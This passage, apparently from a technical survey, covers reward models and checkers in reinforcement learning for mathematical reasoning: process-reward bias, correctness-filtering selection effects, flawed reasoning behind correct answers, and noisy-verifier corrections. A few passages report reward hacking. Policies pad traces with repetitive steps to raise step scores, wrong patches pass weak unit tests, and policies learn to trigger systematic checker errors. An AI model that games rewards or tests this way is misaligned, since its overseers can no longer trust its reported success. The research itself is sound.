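Human step labels do not guarantee a reliable process reward model either. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model, accepted 95.4% of the correct steps in the PRMBench benchmark and 69.3% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, people marked 73.1% of steps as correct, although only 14.2% of the traces were correct throughout. Filtering by answer did not cause this imbalance, but the one-success rule can also skew labels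 toward "correct".

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong outputs does more damage than rejecting right ones. For example, a policy might have a pass rate p of 0.26 and be paired with a reward model that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. If the reward model accepts every correct solution and 20% of the wrong ones, a solution picked from those it accepts is correct 0.26/(0.26 + 0.74 × 0.2), or 64%, of the time, however many samples are drawn. If it instead accepts half of the correct solutions and no wrong ones, 16 samples contain an accepted solution 89% of the time, and the success rate approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

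The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives depends on one of the error rates being zero. When there are false positives, false negatives are harmful too. A model that accepts half of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones has a ceiling of 47%, not 64%, because the ratio between the two acceptance rates sets the ceiling.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of possible next steps after the same partial trace, one correct and one incorrect, and penalises it unless the correct step scores clearly higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To create more, Agrawal and colleagues treated a later step from the same trace as a wrong next step, which brought the total to about 220,000. They also ordered the pairs from easy to hard.

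PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct steps to that for incorrect steps rose from 1.4 to 1.9. Comparisons on a smaller dataset reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted only to 61.1%, and extra data without comparisons reduced it only to 67.0%. One drawback is that a later step may be true but premature, so the model partly learns to score steps on their order in the solution instead of their validity.

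PRISM gave mixed results as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original reward model, and accuracy on MATH-500 improved by 1.6 points. Scores on two harder benchmarks fell slightly, and both policies scored zero on AIME.

### How selection shifts a trait

Correct traces differ from the rest in more than their answers. Let A be any measurable trait of a trace, such as careful reasoning, length or a confident tone, and let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The mean of A among correct traces is E[AC]/E[C], where E denotes the average over all traces. Subtracting the overall mean gives

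E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C])/E[C] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

Filtering for correctness shifts a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and correctness, divided by the pass rate. Traits that correlate positively with correctness become more common, and those that correlate negatively become rarer. For a given covariance, the shift is larger when fewer traces are correct.

In the earlier example with careful reasoning and guessing, 20% of all traces are careful, 26% are correct and 18% are both. The covariance between being careful and being correct is 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.26, or 0.128. Dividing this by 0.26, the share of traces that are correct, gives 0.49, which is the difference between the share of careful traces among correct traces (69%) and among all traces (20%).

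The identity comes from Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They studied tests of faithfulness, which check whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Some researchers run these tests only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic tasks, changed an intermediate value in each and recorded whether the answer changed as it should.

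GLM-5.3 responded properly on 50.7% of 1,000 tasks, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models with imperfect accuracy had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was significant on its own.

Pan and Pan did not train any reward models, so applying their result to rewards is an inference. The algebra carries over safely because the identity holds for any two measured quantities. But the 7.4-point figure is specific to their test and can't be used to predict how far filtering would shift a learned reward.

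### Two routes to the same answer

Some of these gaps arise because models get more easy questions right and often reason better on them, so a filter that favours easy questions raises both accuracy and reasoning quality. In Pan and Pan's data for GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations per task accounted for 43% of the gap.

Selection can also create a relationship between independent traits. Suppose a policy reasons soundly on 40% of attempts and, independently, has memorised the answer on 30%, and that either is enough for a correct answer. It then answers correctly 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of the time.

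| Share of traces with sound reasoning | All traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer memorised | 40% | 40% |
| Answer not memorised | 40% | 100% |

Across all traces, whether the model memorised the answer is unrelated to whether its reasoning is sound. Selecting only correct traces links the two, because if the model didn't memorise the answer, only sound reasoning could have produced it. Statisticians call this collider bias, because memorisation and sound reasoning both lead to the same effect, a correct answer, and selecting on that effect links them.

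Suppose people grade the reasoning only in traces with correct answers, and a reward model learns to predict their grades from signs of memorisation. It learns to give full marks to any trace without those signs. These marks are accurate for traces with correct answers, but across all traces, only 40% of those given full marks have sound reasoning.

This example is hypothetical. Pan and Pan's theory covers the same mechanism, but they found no shortcut use with their detector in the main experiments, so they do not attribute the gap to this mechanism.

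### When a learned reward stays unbiased

Filtering leaves a trait's average unchanged if the trait is uncorrelated with correctness or if every trace is correct.

A reward model has to learn how a trait depends on the text, so a different condition applies. Training on correct traces alone gives the right prediction if, among traces that look alike to the model, the trait is unrelated to correctness. A model that read the text perfectly would meet this condition, because the full text determines both whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer is correct. The condition would fail for a model that relies on cruder cues, such as length or familiar phrasing. Even a model that read perfectly would have to extrapolate to failed traces, because it would have seen none in training.

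An outcome reward model can't learn to distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones if the filter has removed all the incorrect ones. Every remaining label is 1, so a model that outputs 1 for every trace fits the data perfectly.

The simplest solution is to keep the failures. If there are too many, the developer can keep a random fraction of them and give each a larger weight. In the careful-or-guess example, 260 of the 1,000 traces are correct, of which 180 are careful, and 740 are wrong, of which 20 are careful. Keeping every correct trace and a random tenth of the wrong ones leaves 334 traces on average, of which 54% are careful. Counting each kept failure ten times restores the true share of 20%. The developer must know the probability of keeping each trace, and every probability must be above zero, because weighting can't recover a kind of trace that the developer never keeps.

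If developers balance the labels by training an outcome reward model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces when the true pass rate is 26%, its scores overstate the odds of success by a factor of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Dividing the odds by that factor corrects the scores without changing the ranking of traces.

Weights based on a guess about what drove the selection are less dependable. Pan and Pan estimated each task's chance of a correct answer from its number of operations and reweighted the correct traces accordingly. The reweighting removed only 23% to 34% of the gap for GLM-5.3. They recommend measuring all traces where possible.

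### Learning a reward from an expert's answers

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method that keeps the failures and uses them as negative examples. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert, here a person or a strong language model that has written out solutions. R-AIRL sorts the policy's traces by whether their answers are correct. If all the expert's traces were labelled good and all the policy's bad, the reward model could tell them apart by recognising the expert's style.

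| Positive set | Negative set |
|---|---|
| The expert's traces | The expert's traces with errors inserted |
| The policy's traces that match the expert's answer | The policy's traces that do not match it |

A network called the critic takes a trace and estimates D, the probability that the trace belongs to the positive set. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half. Training alternates between training the critic on new traces and updating the policy with GRPO, using the critic's scores.

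Fanconi and colleagues varied the density of the reward by having the critic score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table gives single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects.

| Training method | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
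| Fine-tuning on the expert's traces | 70.1% | 66.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 64.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 89.0% | 83.3% | 53.5% | 48.4% |

Across three models and three datasets, the sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Training with a direct reward for correct answers beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine cases. Dense rewards were the least stable, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

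R-AIRL, which Fanconi and colleagues present as a method for settings without a checker, compares the policy's answer with the expert's. This comparison is a correctness check whenever the expert is right, and most of the benefit seems to come from it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 31% on GSM8K when the critic learned without answer agreement and 56% with it. Adding the corrupted expert traces made the critic better at telling correct traces from incorrect ones, but accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%.

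They call the supervision "intentionally weak" because matching answers can hide errors and a mismatch can penalise partly correct work. The problem is clearest in the dense critic, where every token gets the label of its whole trace. The wrong line "7 × 12 = 74" therefore counts as good in trace 4, and the correct line "7 × 12 = 84" counts as bad in trace 2. Since the critic's input is only the text so far, its best estimate is the chance that a trace with this beginning will end up in the positive set. This estimate is a kind of value, averaged over the expert's, the policy's and the corrupted traces, and it differs from validity for the same reasons that a Monte Carlo count does.

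The critics could still locate some errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the dense critics, that drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critics had trained on solutions corrupted in the same ways, so the test is weaker evidence of how well they locate errors that a policy makes on its own.

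## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

One AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the squared length of diagonal BD in every such rhombus. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trace in which Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, reaches the correct answer, 480.

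The trace begins with the false claim that the rhombus must be a square. A square on this hyperbola has a squared diagonal of 960. But the trace then places a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal. That point is a/√2 from the origin instead of a/2, which halves the result to 480. As in trace 4 of the pencil question, the two errors cancel out and the checker returns 1.

### How common flawed successes are

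The most careful measurements come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first wrong step in solutions by 12 open-weight models. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Flawed solutions generally needed more experts to reach agreement, so the dropped ones may have included a disproportionate share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning.

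Later studies mostly use language models to judge the reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B examine traces with correct answers from three models. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Claude to examine traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 traces by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists read 174 of the traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements.

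| Source | Questions | Judge | Correct traces that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K (grade school) | Human experts | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH (competition) | Human experts | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | Human experts | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH (olympiad) | Human experts | 51.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | DAPO's training problems | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
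| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | Claude | 26.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics from Humanity's Last Exam | Physicists and language models | 15.6% |

In the human-annotated data, the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers rises steeply with difficulty. Newer models do better on very hard questions, although the rates for physics and mathematics are not directly comparable.

These rates count any error, including ones that had no effect on the answer. Of the 24 flawed successes that Yeadon and colleagues found, eight had errors that the model repaired or made while exploring an idea. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors too small to change the answer. Only two, or 1.3% of all correct traces, had an error in the argument that supported the answer. In one, the task was to count the eigenvalues below 14, and the trace included the false claim that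 two of them were equal. Both are below 14, at about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still right.

Language models are unreliable judges of such traces. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to separate the flawed successes from correct traces without errors. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, was 0.586, where chance is 0.5. Giving them the reference answer raised it only to 0.597. With the answer, they caught about 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers, but no more of the flawed successes. A judge that has the reference answer can spot a wrong answer without reading the reasoning, but this doesn't help with flawed successes because their answers are correct.

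Without the reference answer, the eight judges' balanced accuracy across all traces ranged from 0.525 to 0.844. Qwen3-32B, the judge that Ding and colleagues used, scored 0.528, although on harder material than theirs.

### Why rewarding answers might favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR improves reasoning even though the checker never reads it. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete, and they make two assumptions:

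1. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability, β.
2. The group of traces is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and it contains both right and wrong answers.

Let v be the probability that a trace's reasoning is sound. The pass rate is then p = vα + (1 − v)β, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p from α and from β and dividing by σ gives the average GRPO advantages:

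sound reasoning: (1 − v)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −v(α − β)/σ.

The advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning whenever α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily raises v.

If careful reasoning counts as sound and guessing as unsound, the careful-or-guess example has v = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The average advantage is +1.46 for careful traces and −0.36 for guesses. The average for guesses is low only because nine in ten are wrong. A correct guess gets +1.69, the same as a correct careful trace.

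How often flawed reasoning produces correct answers later depends on what the policy learns from these updates. If it learns which method to use, one round of exact imitation reduces the share of guesses among correct traces from 31% to about 5%. If it learns to reproduce whole traces, the share stays at 31% and every trace passes, so β equals α and training no longer favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but rewarding lucky traces also raises it.

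They acknowledge that their first assumption can also fail. A model may have a bias from its original training that leads to the right answer for the wrong reason, and RLVR would then reinforce the bias. Memorised answers are a likely example. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards. Human annotators sorted its solutions that reached correct answers through flawed reasoning into six kinds, including "miracle steps", where a correct expression appears without any derivation.

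The researchers then made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They think memorisation probably contributed, because many of the answers are hard to guess.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues tested their argument with a stricter version of Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled traces has the correct answer. An untrained model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version on Pass@K when K is large. Some researchers have inferred that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. CoT-Pass@K counts a trace only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If D of G sampled traces qualify, the estimate for one problem is

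1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR, using DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to check each reasoning trace three times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RLVR model had a higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, although the base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

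Judge errors matter more as K grows. If a model produces 50 flawed successes on a problem and the judge wrongly accepts each with probability 5%, it accepts at least one of them 92% of the time. Such errors favour the model with more flawed successes, so they probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Wrongly rejecting valid solutions could exaggerate the gap. The judge is instructed to treat missing steps as flaws, so it may reject valid but terse solutions, which are more typical of models without reasoning training. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable.

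They also repeated DAPO's training and tracked the share of traces with correct answers that also had sound reasoning, which rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its traces still contained flaws.

Ding and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct traces with flaws stayed at about 30%. Ye and colleagues started from the same model and found flaws in only 8% of correct traces after GRPO, compared with 26.3% before training. The 8% covers test questions only, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. The share would stay constant if training led the model to reproduce whole traces, and fall if the model learned better methods. The three studies used different judges and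 questions, so their results cannot show which effect dominates.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning can also be valid without influencing the answer. A model's answer might be fixed at 34 as soon as it reads the pencil question, before it writes "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 50 = 34". *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that do not depend on whether the steps are valid.

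Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once and record p_k, the probability of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.

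Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini for an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 even if it is missing steps, so a low average is more informative than a high one.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers. Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

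Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models were on average about 5 points more accurate than those trained to reason. Where at least one measure ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore seems to have contributed little on tasks where both measures were low.

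These results are compatible with those on CoT-Pass@K, because validity, influence on the answer and sufficiency for a reader are different properties. But they show that the argument for RLVR is likely to fail when the answer does not depend on the trace. In that case, sound and unsound traces succeed equally often (α = β), both average advantages are zero, and RLVR can raise accuracy without favouring sound reasoning. Olympiad problems usually need a long derivation, so α is more likely to exceed β there than on a puzzle that the model can learn to answer at once.

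Training the model on a few good examples before RLVR made a large difference. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. They then ran RLVR as before.

| Expert traces used first | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
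| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Some of that gain may come from problem-solving strategies in the expert traces.

Adding either CIR or SR to the reward also worked, without any expert traces. Training on one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A policy could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also computed SR with paraphrases of the question removed, and that score improved too.

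### Penalising flawed successes

A more direct remedy is to have a judge find flawed successes and reduce their reward. Ding and colleagues first tried giving them the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. The slower start suggests that flawed successes are useful while a model can rarely produce sound ones.

FAPO gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, 0 to a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning, and −1 to a wrong answer. While wrong answers outnumber soundly reasoned correct ones, the group's mean reward is negative, so a correct answer with flawed reasoning still has a positive advantage. Once soundly reasoned correct answers outnumber wrong ones, that advantage becomes negative, without anyone having to decide when to make the switch.

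FAPO outperformed the GRPO baseline on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with a lower share of flawed successes and less than 20% more training time. Qwen3-32B measured that share and also labelled the training data for FAPO's 4-billion-parameter judge, so the two models may miss the same errors. The researchers also checked some traces by hand.

Mang and colleagues instead score the whole trace against a marking scheme written for each problem. Models trained this way produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for training on answers alone. The method also reduced miracle steps by 71%.

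### PROF: selecting traces by their steps

PROF, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, uses a process reward model to choose training traces but leaves the reward itself unchanged:

1. Sample more traces than the update needs and check their answers.
2. Score every step with the process reward model and average the scores over each trace, with a penalty for traces that have only one step or too many.
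3. Separate correct traces from wrong ones, and decide how many of each to keep so that the numbers are as equal as possible.
4. Keep the correct traces with the highest averages and the wrong traces with the lowest.
5. Update the policy on the kept traces with GRPO.

For example, if five of eight traces are correct and the update needs four, PROF keeps the two correct traces with the best-supported steps and the two wrong traces with the worst-supported steps. Dropping the wrong traces with better-supported steps avoids penalising steps that may be sound. A variant, PROF-POS, chooses the wrong traces at random.

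The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with step scores added to the reward | PROF | PROF-POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 22.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the scores to the reward worked less well than plain GRPO on all three models, because the policy learned to pad its traces with repetitive steps. PROF needs extra samples and a second model to score them, but it still outperformed GRPO when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same estimated amount of compute.

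The filter is imprecise. In the sample where 26.3% of correct traces were flawed, discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct traces removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the kept traces were still flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later found flaws in 6% of the correct test answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with GRPO, so most of the decline from 26.3% also occurred under GRPO, without the filter.

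### VeriGate: using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the process reward model only in groups where every answer is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If all the answers are right, it adds no signal.

When every answer in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the trace. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. VeriGate then subtracts the average of all such sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in the step.

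The sums also favour early steps, regardless of quality, because an early step's sum includes more scores. If every trace in a group has three steps and every step scores 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks one way for a policy to exploit the scores. But the proof does not cover adding the same amount to every step's score, because that raises early sums more than late ones.

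Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report these gains as about 20% and 12% by averaging the relative improvements on each benchmark. For the larger model, AIME alone accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points, because solving three of its problems instead of two counts as a 50% improvement. The gate clearly helped, since without it the smaller model's accuracy on AMC, another mathematics competition, fell from 27.7% to 7.2%.

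VeriGate does not correct flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer. It gives a trace like the one about the rhombus the same advantage as GRPO does, because it ignores step scores once any answer in the group is right. The method might still improve reasoning indirectly by teaching better steps on questions the model cannot yet solve. Outputs from the policy trained with VeriGate averaged 0.142 when scored by a different process reward model, compared with 0.033 for a policy trained on step scores instead of the answer check. This result favours the gate over step scores alone, but the comparison did not include plain GRPO.

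## Checker errors and their statistical correction

A checker can misjudge the answer itself, aside from any problem with the reasoning. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs it rejects.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that their direction depends mainly on what the checker tests and who built it. Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers accepted by the rule-based mathematics checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) were correct, but that the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of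 correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. These false negatives became more common as the policies got stronger.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, because wrong programs can pass a few weak tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. Tests that language models wrote to close such gaps often rejected the correct reference solution.

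Judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, but there are exceptions. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, for example, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured a reward model that accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. The table adds figures from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested checkers on outputs from Qwen3-4B.

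| Checker | Material | FNR | FPR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Public unit tests | CodeContests | 0% | 8.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Public unit tests | TACO (programming) | 0% | 12.1% | Xu and colleagues |
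| Constraint checks | ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 0% | 65.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| The model judging its own work | OlympiadBench | about 0.5% | 87.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The zeros for tests and constraints hold by construction, because every correct solution must pass them.

A checker with a low FPR can still produce mostly wrong training examples when few of the outputs it checks are correct. On TACO, the tests rejected 87.9% of the wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Only about 6% of all the programs were correct, so the 12.1% of wrong programs that passed outnumbered the correct ones.

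### How random errors scale the update

Suppose the checker's errors are random, with probabilities that depend only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer then earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both:

average observed reward = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of correctness. It is negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

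The constant FPR drops out of the average REINFORCE update, just as a baseline does, leaving J∇p, where p is the true pass rate.

Suppose the judge in the table grades the policy from the careful-or-guess example. The judge has an FPR of 0.336 and an FNR of 0.162, so J is 0.502. The policy's true pass rate is 0.26.

| | Perfect checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed reward | 0.26 | 0.47 |
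| Average advantage of a correct answer | +0.74 | +0.37 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.26 | −0.13 |

The judge's average label overestimates the pass rate by 0.21. The update points in the same direction as ∇p but is only half as long. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which the errors raise slightly here, so in a large group the signal falls to 44% of the size it would have without errors.

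This guarantee applies to each question separately. When error rates differ between questions, each question's gradient is weighted by its own J. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If its FPR were the same for all questions, training on its labels would shift weight towards easy ones.

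Many real errors are systematic rather than random. One configuration in Xin's audit accepts every answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do far more damage than one would expect from J.

### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the formula by flipping test verdicts at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

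| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed at zero and collapsed just below it.

False positives harm training more than false negatives do at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for late training, where the error rate falls as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. But 1/t is the slower decline, so that result implies false negatives should slow training more, which is the opposite of what they observed.

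GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the difference better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, a checker with an FNR of 0.7 and no false positives gives almost every trace a 0, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19. With an FPR of 0.7 and no false negatives, the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing by the smaller number makes the step 2.3 times as large in a very large group, and about 1.25 times as large in the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used. Above a pass rate of one half, the checker with false positives gives the larger step.

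The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, so errors affect only how fast the model learns. The experiment was too short to test this. The prediction fails if training includes a penalty for drift, because the penalty offsets a weaker reward signal sooner. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in this case, the policy still improves on its starting point but settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards.

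*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a direct test on GSM8K with two small Qwen2.5 models. The accuracy gap from injected errors persisted even when the trainer sampled many more traces per question. This suggests that more compute will not make up for a poor checker, but it is weaker evidence against the theory, which concerns longer training rather than more traces per question.

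Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, inverted every reward on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. J is −1 on an inverted question and 1 on the others, so it averaged 0.2 in that run. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, although J averaged 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning at that value.

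### Backward and forward corrections

If the trainer knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. The idea of building an unbiased substitute reward from known error rates comes from the earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. For the judge in the example, the corrected reward is 1.32 for acceptance and −0.67 for rejection. A correct answer then earns an average of 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is 1, and a wrong answer earns an average of 0. The correction also makes the reward noisier. When J is 0.1, the rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 10.

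The forward correction needs only the FNR. It weights accepted traces by FNR and rejected traces by FNR − 1, which makes the average update point in the direction of the clean gradient. For the judge, these weights are 0.162 and −0.838. A correct trace then has an average weight of zero and a wrong one has −J, or −0.502, so the average update is J∇p. The trainer does not divide by J, which would amplify the noise.

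If the checker's error rates are the same on every question, these formulas only shift or rescale the observed reward. The average REINFORCE update points in the right direction even without them, so a higher learning rate would correct its size just as well. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the corrections, so both teams apply them after that step. Any gains may therefore come partly from a different balance between the reward and the drift penalty, or from less noise.

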